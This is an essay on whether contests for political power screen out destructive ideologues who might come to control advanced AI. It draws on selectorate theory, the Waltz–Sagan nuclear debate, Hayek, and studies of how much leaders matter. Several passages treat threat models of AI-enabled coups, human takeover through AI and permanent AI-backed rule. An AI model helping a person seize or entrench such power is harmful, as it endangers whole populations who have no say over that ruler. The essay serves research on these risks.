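# Does competition for political power filter out destructive ideologues who might control AI?

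## What is the claim, and whom is it about?

Political selection is the process that determines who gains power. It includes elections, promotion through a party, palace intrigue, civil war, and struggles inside companies over who runs them. Political scientists and psychologists study which kinds of people these processes favour, and one common view is that they work against fanatics. Winning high office takes years of bargaining and accurate guesses about other people, and fanatics ought to be bad at both.

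In one sentence, the claim is that anyone able to win and keep great power must be too pragmatic to be a destructive fanatic.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) what the Russian president would do with the world if a very capable AI let him learn anything he liked, made him wiser and freed him from the need to cling to office. (CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", means what people would want after such a process.) Habryka expected a mostly good result. He granted that some minds would use such power to torture people on a vast scale, but guessed that this takes fanatical dedication "of the kind that isn't compatible with actively being in power". He argued that top positions are highly competitive and that the people in them need largely intact minds to do the job. He wrote the essay quickly and hoped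 that someone would make the case better.

### Entry, contest and removal

The filter, if there is one, is whatever makes destructive ideologues rarer among people who hold power than among people who seek it. Three stages are relevant to this filter.

Entry is about who seeks power at all. Someone who thinks ordinary politics is corrupt may found a sect or write pamphlets and never run for office, so no rival has to beat them. Conviction can also draw people into politics who would otherwise have stayed out. Entry determines how many aspirants are ideologues, so its effect is visible only in a comparison of aspirants with the general population.

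The contest stage determines who wins among those who seek power, and Habryka's argument is mainly about this stage. Testing it requires comparing winners with losers, because a study of winners alone cannot separate the effects of the contest from those of entry.

Removal concerns which leaders lose power after winning it. A filter that acts only at this stage can shorten a disaster but may not prevent one, because the leader has already held office and may have used its powers.

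*What is malevolence?*, an essay on harmful personality traits, divides its subject in much the same way, into the motivation to gain power, the ability to gain it and the ability to keep it. This division helps in interpreting one of the studies it reports, published in 2022, in which Maier and colleagues gave a short questionnaire on such traits to candidates for German state parliaments. The candidates scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5. The study included candidates whether or not they went on to win, so it is better evidence about who enters politics than about who wins, although a candidate has already won a nomination. It also measured only personality, so it provides no evidence about doctrine. The essay found little direct evidence on whether people with these traits stay in power once they have it.

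### Why the controller's aims count

Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means building an AI that does whatever its controller wants. Success would remove the danger of a powerful system with goals that nobody chose, but the outcome would then depend on the controller's goals. Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes at length an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written widely on AI risk. Karnofsky says that if a head of state has really bad values, there is no reason to assume that great wealth or power will make that person nice.

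An AI need not follow its controller's current wishes. Developers could build it to serve what the controller would want after long reflection, which is the case Habryka had in mind, or to follow a written set of principles. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the researcher David Althaus and his co-authors doubt that either approach removes the problem. They argue that long reflection may make a fanatic more devout and unwavering, and that somebody has to choose the written principles.

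The strength of the filter matters even to more optimistic forecasts. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) considers it fairly likely that the first AIs of general human ability will follow intent or instructions, and that one person or a small group will end up in control of their far more capable successors. Its author expects this to turn out well in most cases, partly because secure power would let people improve, and partly because the author thinks the powerful are only modestly worse in temperament than everyone else. Even so, the author guesses that the risk of a truly horrible outcome is 1 to 10 per cent for the individuals most likely to gain control. That estimate should be lower if contests for power screen out the worst people, and higher if they attract and promote them.

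The claim also has to cover the heads of AI companies and government AI projects, and anyone who might carry out an AI-enabled coup, as well as presidents and party secretaries. Until now a person has needed a state to do harm on the largest scale, but Althaus and colleagues argue that sufficiently powerful technology could remove that need. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) describes the danger of such coups as potentially comparable to that of misaligned AI.

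### Who counts as a destructive ideologue

A destructive ideologue is someone who would cause mass harm, or ruin their own side, for the sake of a doctrine they sincerely hold. Ideological fanaticism is the mindset most likely to produce such a person. Althaus and colleagues attribute most deaths from mass violence since 1800 to this mindset, which they divide into three parts.

- Absolute certainty about facts and morals. The fanatic has found an infallible authority, such as a holy book, a party or a leader, and treats doubt as wicked as well as mistaken. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that the Führer was always right.
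- A division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The second group tends to grow. Islamic State killed other Muslims for insufficient piety, and Stalin had Trotskyists shot.
- Willingness to use any means. If victory will redeem the world, no price in violence or deceit is too high.

Certainty, hatred and readiness for violence each come in degrees, and the most dangerous cases need all three. The paper gives the example of a "Bayesian Nazi", who thinks the doctrine is probable rather than certain and so might still be argued out of it. Certainty gives no motive for mass harm without hatred, and hatred does not lead to harm without some readiness for violence.

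In the comments on his own essay, Habryka called this portrait a caricature. He wrote that most people who join such movements leave them or mellow once their surroundings change, and that hardly anyone defends an ideology at literally all costs. He objected most to the accompanying estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people are fanatics. Defenders replied that the portrait describes the far end of a scale, and that even a small number of such people is dangerous if they control a state.

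Habryka has the stronger case on how many fanatics there are. The proxy for fanaticism is support for ideological violence, much of it measured by opinion surveys, and people can agree with a survey item while still being open to persuasion. The definition also affects whether competition for power seems to filter fanatics out. If only people who are completely beyond persuasion count, there are very few fanatics anywhere, and their absence from high office would prove little. If a survey answer is enough, many officeholders presumably count and the filter has already failed. Defining ideologues by their conduct avoids both problems. A leader who would kill on a large scale for a doctrine then counts, even if they have private doubts or might have turned out differently in other company.

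### Egoists, careerists and reformers

Malevolence means strongly elevated narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. Roughly, these are an inflated sense of one's own importance, a habit of manipulating others for gain, callousness without guilt, and pleasure in other people's suffering. Althaus and colleagues give the serial killer Ted Bundy as their example of a malevolent man with no ideology. Malevolent people are generally out for themselves, whereas many fanatics will accept poverty, prison or death for their cause, so a bribe or threat that works on a selfish person may not work on a fanatic.

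A person can have dark traits and also be a sincere ideologue. Stalin very probably had highly elevated dark traits, and he also repeatedly risked prison and his life for communism, as *What is malevolence?* points out. Althaus and colleagues think that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always combine the two. This makes it hard to tell from history whether a ruthless believer reached the top because of the ruthlessness, the belief or both.

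Cynical opportunists profess the doctrine for personal gain. Althaus and colleagues suppose that most of the Chinese Communist Party's more than 100 million members are careerists. They cite a 2023 Pew Research Center analysis in which 40 per cent of members believed in feng shui, a belief at odds with Marxism, and guess that 5 to 25 per cent are true believers. Opportunists can do great harm when ordered to, but they have no reason to continue a policy once it stops serving them.

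Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic either. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. It would be a loss if a filter kept out everyone with firm principles, including King.

Mass killing also doesn't require a doctrine. A reader replying to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the Mongol conquests as an example of atrocity for the sake of conquest. If that is right, even a filter that removed every ideologue would leave some very dangerous people competing for power.

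### Harm to others and ruin of one's own side

"Destructive" can mean harming other people for a doctrine, as the Nazis did in the Holocaust, or ruining one's own state or movement for it. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which Althaus and colleagues attribute partly to fanatical overconfidence, brought a previously isolationist United States into the war against Japan. Islamic State wasted resources holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of no strategic value, because prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Some policies do both kinds of damage. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrialisation and collective farming, led to one of the deadliest famines in history and set back the state he was trying to build. Nazi antisemitism drove out Jewish scientists who then worked for Germany's enemies.

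Competition for power might well filter out ideologues whose doctrines would ruin themselves and their supporters, but miss those who would harm others. The generals, financiers and party colleagues whose support a leader needs stand to lose their positions or their lives if the doctrine leads to disaster, so they have a reason to back someone else. They have much less reason to object when the victims are a minority or a foreign population with no say in who rules, and they may even profit from the victims' property and jobs. The contest also tests a narrow set of skills. It punishes aspirants who misjudge rivals, money or armed force, but the winner's plans for people outside the contest may never come up.

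Dogmatism in one area also doesn't have to spoil judgement in another. Althaus and colleagues describe "pragmatic compartmentalization", in which fanatics reason quite empirically about what brings them power but don't question their doctrine in other areas. Althaus and colleagues consider Hitler, Stalin and Mao to have been remarkably good at gaining power.

Habryka's argument about intact minds therefore fits self-ruin fairly well. To cover harm to others, it also needs the premise that a mind sound enough to win power would drop a harmful doctrine once it had the facts and time to think. Habryka accepts this premise because he thinks true beliefs are useful and competent people know it. Commenters on his essay raised two objections. The first was that hatred can outlive the belief that produced it. A zealot who learned that there is no God might still want a hell, because he has come to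 see the torment of sinners as justice. The second was that an aspirant has to stay sane while seeking power, but a ruler who feels secure does not. The commenter thought that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea had grown more brutal as the checks on them fell away. If so, competition for power may fail to filter out even self-ruin, because it appears only after the ruler has won.

### Four answers

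Habryka is among those who think that competition for political power filters out destructive ideologues. Althaus and colleagues worry far more about fanatics than he does, but they note that intolerance makes it hard to build a coalition beyond a narrow base of believers, which is part of the case for his view.

Others think contests for power favour the worst people. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, suggests that the person who seizes power through AI might well be a "self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person", and that this selection effect could be very strong. The dark triad consists of the malevolent traits listed above, except sadism. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power and that their traits may help them rise.

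Whether political competition filters out destructive ideologues may depend on how they seek power. Most fanatical rulers seem to have taken power through a coup or revolution, as Lenin and Mao did, and *What is malevolence?* cites the political scientist Jeff Colgan's argument that revolutionary politics selects for ambition, ruthlessness and tolerance of risk. An election or a long career in a bureaucracy might select for other traits.

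The remaining answer is that individual leaders matter little, because political instability, institutions and extremist ideologies produce atrocities more or less regardless of who is in charge. Althaus and Baumann set out this view and then partly dispute it. Habryka, who also believes in the filter, holds a version of it. He argues that in a regime that depends on a few key supporters, any leader has to be cruel to stay in power.

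## Why might a contest for power remove ideologues, and why might it not?

### Rulers have to pay their supporters

Selectorate theory is the best-developed account of rulers who depend on a few key supporters. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) sets out the theory, which assumes that every leader wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the royal family in Saudi Arabia. The winning coalition is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The theory also covers companies and other organisations with a leader, so it bears on contests inside AI firms.

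A leader always has rivals, such as election candidates or military plotters. The leader raises revenue and spends it on public goods, which benefit everybody, and on private rewards for a coalition of supporters. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the speaker explains that a leader has to pay the coalition just enough that its members would not do better by defecting to a rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders with larger coalitions put more emphasis on effective public policy, because private rewards become expensive when divided among many people.

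On this account, commitment to a doctrine is a disadvantage. If a ruler funds a holy war with money his generals expected for themselves, they have a reason to listen to a rival. Someone seeking power who thinks bribery is sinful may never build a coalition. People who care most about doctrine should therefore lose to people who care most about holding office, or learn to behave like them. If so, the filter works at both the contest stage and the removal stage.

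How much a ruler can spend on his doctrine depends on how easily he can replace his supporters. A simplified version of the theory, with invented figures, shows why. Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year and needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 200. A challenger can promise to split the whole sum among ten people, giving each $10 million. But a supporter who defects has only a one in twenty chance of a lasting place among the challenger's ten, so the promise is worth $500,000 to him. The ruler can therefore keep all ten loyal for a little over $5 million, leaving almost $95 million for palaces or his doctrine.

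Now suppose the ruler needs 100 supporters from the same 200. The challenger can promise only $1 million each, but each person has a one in two chance of a place in the new coalition, so the promise is again worth $500,000. The ruler must pay each of his 100 supporters that much to keep them loyal, or $50 million in total. In general, he must spend a fraction W/S of his revenue on loyalty, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. The full theory includes other factors, such as public goods, but it also implies that coalitions are most loyal when W is small relative to S.

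Selectorate theory gives much more reason to expect the filter to work in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that leaders have more trouble keeping office in systems that reward good policy, which are mostly democracies. Their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, is partly an attempt to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others stay in power through corruption, war and misery. A ruler who depends on a small coalition can ruin his country for a doctrine and stay in power if he keeps paying the few people who could remove him.

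The theory also assumes part of what a believer in the filter needs to show. If every leader wants office above all, the model contains no destructive ideologues. An ideologue added to the model loses, but only if his supporters want money. Supporters who share his doctrine may back him for the doctrine alone. In the movements that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes, members compete to express the most extreme views to prove their loyalty, and they punish the slightest dissent, so a moderate would lose support.

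A review for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, found the book persuasive and its statistics supportive, though the book sometimes seemed to fit historical events to the model after the fact. Those statistics cover the policies that different regimes produce and how long their leaders last. They are evidence about incentives and removal, but don't show whether ideologues lose contests more often than other people do.

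### Dogmatists misjudge the world and repel allies

A second argument for the filter is that people who are certain of a doctrine tend to discount bad news, which quickly leads to setbacks in a struggle for power. A contender who overestimates his popular support may call an uprising that nobody joins. One who believes history guarantees victory may reject a deal he needed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists poor reasoning about evidence among the main disadvantages fanatics face, along with a weak starting position.

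Fanatics also struggle to build broad coalitions, partly because they hold sacred values, which they will not trade for money or other material benefits. Most alliances require each partner to give something up, and a fanatic may regard that as betrayal. Potential allies also have to consider their own safety, because a movement that shoots its heretics could one day classify them as heretics too. Powerful people do sometimes act on this kind of fear. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his former lieutenants arrested Lavrenty Beria, who ran the security police and could have killed any of them. But they were protecting themselves, and the danger came from his control of the police rather than from his beliefs.

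According to the same paper, fanatics also have some advantages. They will go to extremes that their rivals avoid, they can attract large and devoted followings, and their movements have often survived upheaval intact or even stronger. Whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages probably depends on the contest. Refusing to compromise is a handicap in a cabinet that decides by majority, but it may help in a civil war, where a reputation for never surrendering can hold an army together. Psychologists have measured some of the disadvantages of dogmatism in experiments, though the participants were not competing for power.

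### Waltz on cautious rulers

Political scientists have long debated a similar question, whether a fanatic with nuclear weapons would use them. *With Nothing to Lose* (The American Interest, 2013) describes the two sides of the debate over Iran. One side held that Iran's rulers weigh costs and can tell when an action they are considering would be suicidal. The other feared that they might be religious fanatics who embrace death for their faith and whom no threat would deter.

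Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, was the best-known optimist. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he considered the rulers whom Westerners least trusted with the bomb. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but quickly stopped goading Britain when it seemed Britain might send troops. When Libya and Egypt raided each other in 1977, both sides kept the fighting limited, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya was open to mediation by other Arab leaders. Waltz thought both men became cautious when punishment might have cost them their rule, because "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule".

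Waltz argued that a nuclear-armed enemy frightens almost any ruler into caution, whatever sort of person the ruler is. This is a claim about incentives, not a claim that hard politics weeds out reckless people. Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* quotes him as saying that his theory of international politics "requires no assumptions of rationality". At a 2007 debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, published as *A nuclear Iran*, Waltz said that it doesn't matter who has nuclear weapons, because everyone who gets them behaves with caution. If he is right, the world can survive nuclear-armed fanatics even if no contest for power ever filters one out.

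A commentary that the peace network TRANSCEND republished comes closer to an argument from selection. Its author denies that North Korea's ruling family is crazy, and points out that the Kims have stayed in power for seven decades in difficult circumstances. This is good evidence that they are skilled but poor evidence that their aims are harmless, since over the same decades they have run political prison camps and left much of the population malnourished.

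Waltz's examples have the same limitation. Amin was cautious towards Britain while he killed Ugandans. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz cited China's external behaviour during the "frightful decade" of the Cultural Revolution as evidence of caution, but the violence of that decade took place inside China. His argument gives a much stronger reason to expect leaders to avoid ruining their own side than to expect them to spare people who cannot retaliate.

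Hitler is the hardest case for Waltz, who argued that Hitler's calculations between 1936 and 1939 were realistic, that the threat of massive destruction in Germany would almost surely have deterred him, and that his generals might have refused an insane order. By Waltz's account, Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945 and nobody responded. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan answered that Hitler did not fear the consequences of war, and that by 1945 he thought the German people deserved destruction because they had proved unworthy of him. Both accounts can be true if Hitler could be deterred while he was winning but not once he had lost. In that case, the restraint in 1945 came from his subordinates, and it would have been absent if he had not needed subordinates to carry out his orders.

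Waltz (2012) later applied his argument to Iran in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, writing that the country's policy was made by "perfectly sane ayatollahs who want to survive". CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford University, reports that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed many of its senior leaders. Iran's rulers may have wanted to survive as much as Waltz supposed, but that did not ensure their survival.

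Waltz's 1981 paper makes an important exception for overwhelmingly strong states, which can stay radical in foreign policy. He was reassured because no new nuclear state would be that strong. A person whose AI gave them a decisive advantage over every rival would be, and nobody could deter them.

### Hayek's opposing case

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, that some contests favour the worst people. In his view, a dictator who tries to direct a whole society towards one set of ends soon has to choose between ignoring ordinary morals and failing, and from then on the unscrupulous have an advantage. He therefore rejected the idea that thugs had merely happened to found the Nazi regime and that decent people could run the same kind of system for the general good. He thought the old socialist parties lost out in Germany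 and Italy because their democratic ideals kept them from using methods that others were willing to use.

Hayek's argument then follows the would-be dictator as he builds a movement.

1. He needs a large group of people who agree closely enough to impose their views on everyone else. Hayek thought it "probably true" that educated people have more varied tastes and values. The largest uniform group will therefore consist of people with low moral and intellectual standards.
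2. That group is still too small, so he enlarges it by converting the docile and gullible. They have no strong convictions of their own and will accept a ready-made creed if they hear it loudly and often enough.
3. He has to bind these followers together. People agree more easily on hatred of an enemy, or envy of those better off, than on any positive task, so he gives them an enemy. In Germany this was the Jews and in Russia the kulaks, the better-off peasants.
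4. Once in power he needs officials who will deceive, spy and intimidate. People with moral scruples avoid these jobs or do them badly, so readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion. Hayek borrowed a comparison from the economist Frank Knight, who thought a lover of power as likely to be absent from such a government as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

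The last step in Hayek's argument affects who seeks power as well as who wins it, because decent people do not seek it. His whole argument is about societies moving toward totalitarianism, which he insisted are very different from liberal ones. He supported the argument with examples but did not count cases. It also depends heavily on his claim about education, which he made only tentatively.

The bad people Hayek expected such movements to promote were cynics. He thought that ordinary followers were often sincere, with a moral fervour comparable to that of the great religious movements. But because the leader alone decides the ends, his assistants "must have no ideals of their own", since ideals might get in the way of his orders. On a strict reading, this filters ideologues out of every post except the highest.

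The top post matters most, however, and Hayek's third step affects who gets it. A movement held together by hatred of an enemy will favour a leader who can preach that hatred convincingly. A cynic can do this, but a sincere believer may do it better and is less likely to stop after winning. The unprincipled officials will then carry out whatever the believer decides. If Hayek was right about them, a successor who rises through their ranks should be a ruthless careerist, which raises the risk of a malevolent leader but slightly lowers the risk of an ideological one.

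### What a contest can observe

Two politicians in the same party might want to be president for different reasons, one for the money and status and the other to expel a religious minority. For years they both need donors, loyal staff and a reputation for keeping promises, so they behave in much the same way, and their rivals and backers have to guess what they want. Such a contest rewards the more skilled politician and reveals little about what either would do in office.

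A contest for power can filter out ideologues only if their doctrine affects their conduct before they win. An ideologue might refuse a useful ally who doesn't share his doctrine, pick a fight too early, or announce plans that his backers oppose. But a patient ideologue can avoid the early mistakes, and backers who hear his plans may dismiss them as talk or even like them. If doctrine and competence were unrelated, the contest would neither remove ideologues nor promote them. For the contest to filter them out, holding a destructive doctrine must usually damage judgement in ways that matter before the contest is over.

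Winning power can also change people. Years of compromise may turn a zealot into an ordinary officeholder, which would reduce the number of ideologues without defeating any. This would count in favour of the filter only if the person's views had really changed, since someone who has merely learned to keep quiet should still count as an ideologue.

### A worked example

The pass ratio puts these arguments on one scale by dividing an ideologue's chance of winning power by an ordinary aspirant's. A ratio below 1 means the contest filters ideologues out, and a ratio above 1 means it favours them. The figures in this example are invented.

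Let 2 per cent of aspirants be destructive ideologues. If an ordinary aspirant wins with probability q, an ideologue wins with probability rq, where r is the pass ratio. Ideologues who win then make up 0.02 × rq of all aspirants, and ordinary winners make up 0.98 × q. The q cancels when one divides the ideologues by the total, so the share of ideologues among winners is

0.02r / (0.02r + 0.98).

If this share is s and successions are independent, the chance that a country goes through 20 successions without a destructive ideologue is (1 − s)²⁰. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − s)²⁰.

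| Pass ratio (r) | Ideologues among winners | Chance of at least one in 20 successions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 33% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 70% |

Modest differences in each round of a political career can produce ratios as far apart as these, because the overall pass ratio is the product of the ratios in each round. If an ideologue is 80 per cent as likely as an ordinary aspirant to get through each of ten rounds, the overall ratio is about 0.1. If the ideologue is 12 per cent more likely, it is about 3. This is one reason why a long career might filter better than a sudden seizure of power. Gautam Mukunda's theory draws a similar distinction between leaders whom a long career has vetted and those it has not.

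The risk also depends on what share of aspirants are ideologues. Suppose the contest stays as strict as before, with r at 0.1, but a radical movement recruits enough people to raise that share to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one ideologue wins power in 20 successions then rises from 4 to about 20 per cent.

Whether 4 per cent is reassuring depends on what happens after an ideologue wins. Usually a terrible leader eventually dies, loses an election or falls to a coup, and another contest follows. The total harm over a long period is then roughly proportional to the share of ideologues among winners, so a pass ratio of 0.1 prevents about nine tenths of that harm. But if a leader can make their rule permanent, for example with the help of AI, no later contest can replace them. In that case, whether even one ideologue wins matters much more than the average quality of leaders.

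In that situation, a filter that lets through a tenth as many ideologues (r = 0.1) mostly delays the risk. The chance of at least one ideologue reaches 33 per cent after 200 successions, compared with 20 if there is no filter. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent over 20 successions would require a pass ratio of about one fortieth. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) applies the same logic to the nuclear debate, calling it an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time.

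Averages can also hide the few contests that account for most of the risk. Suppose that 19 of the 20 successions take place in calm times with r = 0.1, and one takes place during a national collapse in which ideologues have ten times an ordinary aspirant's chance. The overall risk is then about 20 per cent, and roughly four fifths of it comes from the one crisis. Someone who studied only the calm successions would correctly find a strong filter but badly underestimate the overall risk.

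### Observations that would tell the two cases apart

The most direct test is to compare winners with losers and estimate r, but this is difficult because destructive ideologues are rare. If 2 per cent of aspirants are ideologues and the contest does not filter at all, there is still a 36 per cent chance that 50 leaders in a row will include none. The chance falls to the usual 5 per cent threshold only after about 150 leaders. A few dozen presidents with no destructive ideologue among them are therefore weak evidence of filtering, as is the good record of the nine states with nuclear weapons. Less direct observations may be more useful.

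- How winners behave once they are secure. If contests remove ideologues, leaders who no longer depend on supporters should stay fairly moderate. If supporters were only restraining them, their conduct should get worse as the dependence falls.
- Whether early writings predict later policy. If the struggle for power wears doctrine away, what leaders wrote before they took office should be a poor guide to what they do in it.
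- The effect of a long career. If the filter works by vetting, leaders with long careers should be less extreme than those who arrive suddenly. Hayek's argument gives the opposite prediction about ruthlessness inside a totalitarian party, where each promotion is another test of willingness to do bad things.
- The size of the winning coalition. Selectorate theory implies that doctrines ruinous to the country should be rarer where leaders need the support of many people. A movement whose members all share the doctrine would be an exception.
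- Who suffers. If the contest tests only judgement about power, its winners should seldom destroy their own supporters through foolishness, but they should harm powerless outsiders about as often as the losers would have.

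## Does it matter who holds the highest office?

If competition for power lets only one kind of person through, it should hardly matter which of them holds office. When a ruler dies of a heart attack, his successor should want much the same things and pursue them in much the same way, so the country should carry on as before. If the country changes course instead, the competition has probably let through people who differ in ways that matter.

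Economists have used this reasoning to look for leader effects, the difference that having one leader rather than another makes to an outcome such as growth. Their studies compare leaders who won office with each other, so they test entry and contest together.

A finding that changing leaders has no effect is harder to interpret than a finding that it has one. Successive leaders may be alike because they are all pragmatists, or because their movement promotes only true believers. Or they may differ a great deal but have too little power for their differences to affect outcomes.

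### Deaths in office

Comparing growth under different leaders cannot by itself show whether leaders affect growth, because growth also affects who leads. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom, and high growth makes coups less likely. A leader who takes over in a slump may get the credit for a recovery that would have come anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of a stroke or a plane crash has little to do with the economy.

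They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out 28 assassinations, because trouble in a country can lead to an assassination. That left 65 natural deaths and 12 accidents, including that of Harold Holt, an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving. Fifteen of these cases lacked enough growth data and another five came too soon after a previous leader's death, so the final sample was 57. These leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader in office but otherwise similar. None of them had lost power to a rival, so the removal stage had not filtered them out.

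For each death, Jones and Olken compared average annual growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates under any leader, so they needed to know whether the changes were larger than usual. If leaders make no difference, the change between two averages of T years has a variance of 2σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the country's annual growth. Their statistic, J, divides the square of each change by this variance and averages the result over all Z deaths:

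J = (1/Z) × Σ (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

J should be about 1 if leaders do not matter, and higher if they do. The changes have to be squared because the death of a good leader lowers growth and the death of a bad one raises it, so the two would cancel out in a simple average. The average change was indeed almost exactly zero.

J was 1.31, so growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does. If leaders made no difference, a value this high would turn up about 6 per cent of the time. A second test, which requires fewer assumptions, ranked each change against changes in the same country in other years. The equivalent probability in that test was 1.7 per cent. The result was stronger among leaders who had served at least two years. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the analysis with each death dated five or six years too early, and the effect disappeared.

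J can also be turned into an estimate of how much leaders matter. Let θ be the change in annual growth produced by a leader one standard deviation better than average, and let ρ be the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of his successor. The model then implies

J = 1 + θ²(1 − ρ)T/σ²

The standard deviation of leaders' effects on annual growth, θ, is about 1.5 percentage points, given a J of 1.31, five-year windows, a standard deviation of annual growth (σ) of about 6 percentage points, and no correlation between successive leaders. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would make an economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

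A filter could also hide leader effects. If selection made each leader closely resemble the last, ρ would approach 1 and J would fall towards 1, however powerful the leaders were. The measured value is therefore evidence against the idea that contests for power leave only interchangeable leaders.

### Autocrats and democrats

The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better raises growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Among 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, the value expected if leaders made no difference. Autocrats seemed to matter most where they faced no legislature or political parties.

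Jones and Olken also split the autocrats by how they had gained power, which is the closest their study comes to comparing different contests. Thirteen had seized power and thirteen had gained it another way, such as being chosen by the ruling party. Growth seemed to change somewhat more after the deaths of those who had seized power, as one would expect if coups let through a wider range of people. But the groups were small, and the size of the difference depended on which of the two statistical tests was used.

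Jones and Olken's best-known example is China, where growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after his death in 1976. They link the slow growth to policies such as forced collectivisation, and the improvement to Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978 and moved the country towards markets. Both men rose through the same party, so if competition inside it filtered leaders, it still let through two men with very different economic plans.

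Mozambique changed even more sharply. Samora Machel, a former guerrilla leader, set up a one-party communist state in 1975, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986. Under his successor, Joaquim Chissano, the country moved towards free markets and made peace with its insurgents, and the economy grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year. In Iran, growth recovered after the death of Ayatollah Khomeini, who had described the war with Iraq in strictly religious terms, which reportedly delayed peace talks for years.

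These cases fit the idea that doctrinaire leaders can win power and do great damage, but each has other explanations. The Cold War was ending when Mozambique changed course, which might have led any government to do the same. Iran's war with Iraq ended the year before Khomeini died, so peace may explain much of the recovery. Jones and Olken also picked these examples because they were dramatic, and growth did not visibly change after many of the other leaders' deaths.

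### Leadership or luck?

A leader's sudden death can disrupt a government no matter who takes over, and a test based on sudden deaths might mistake the disruption for a leader effect. Berry and Fowler (2021) raised this objection in *Leadership or luck?* and showed in simulations that such disruption could produce false positives. Disruption probably does not explain the result for autocrats, because growth rose slightly on average after their deaths and the effect remained when Jones and Olken skipped another one or two years after the transition.

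Berry and Fowler's own method uses all leaders, whether or not they died in office. It works as follows.

1. Measure how much of the variation in growth one can account for by knowing who was in office each year.
2. Shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping the length of each leader's term the same, and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. If the real order of leaders fits growth better than nearly all the shuffled ones, leaders probably matter.

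The shuffling is necessary because leaders can seem to explain outcomes they had no effect on. When Berry and Fowler assigned American mayors to random periods, the mayors still appeared to explain 61 per cent of the variation in employment across cities. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and any mayor in office during a run gets the credit or the blame.

For national leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real order of leaders explained growth better than all but 3 of 1,000 random shuffles. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries. A leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is almost exactly Jones and Olken's figure. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that leaders affect growth.

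Berry and Fowler also found little sign of leader effects in countries that had always been democracies. They suggest that democracies may consistently select good leaders, so the differences between them are small. That would be a kind of filter, but a filter for economic competence might not screen out destructive ideologues. Berry and Fowler also point out that a null result does not mean a random citizen would lead just as well. Similarly, their finding that chief executives have little measurable effect on their firms might mean that boards hire similar people, and it is not evidence about what those people would do with political power.

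In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) could distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for only about 45 of the roughly 650 leaders who had served at least three years. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive effect. Raoul Cédras had the most significant negative effect. He was a largely forgotten general whose overthrow of Haiti's first democratically elected president led to crippling foreign sanctions.

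This is compatible with large leader effects overall, because growth is so noisy. In the simulations that Easterly and Pennings used to check their method, luck moves a country's annual growth by about 5 percentage points. Over a six-year term, this averages out to about 2 points (5/√6), still more than the 1.5 points by which leaders' effects typically differ. Assuming that every leader had no effect gives a smaller error than judging leaders by growth during their terms. When growth under one leader was a point higher than under another, their true contributions differed by only 0.18 points on average.

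The noise also weakens removal as a filter. Generals or party colleagues who want to judge a ruler by results may not know for years whether he is causing the country's problems, so they may keep one who is ruining the country or remove one who has merely been unlucky. It would be easier to tell whether he was to blame for a disaster as large as a famine or a lost war.

### Rulers whom nobody chose

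Most European monarchs of the Middle Ages and early modern period inherited their thrones, so they are a useful comparison with leaders who had to win power. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. It builds on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century biologist and historian who graded the monarchs' mental ability and their states' performance. Woods rated 128 of the rulers as clearly incapable and 123 as clearly capable.

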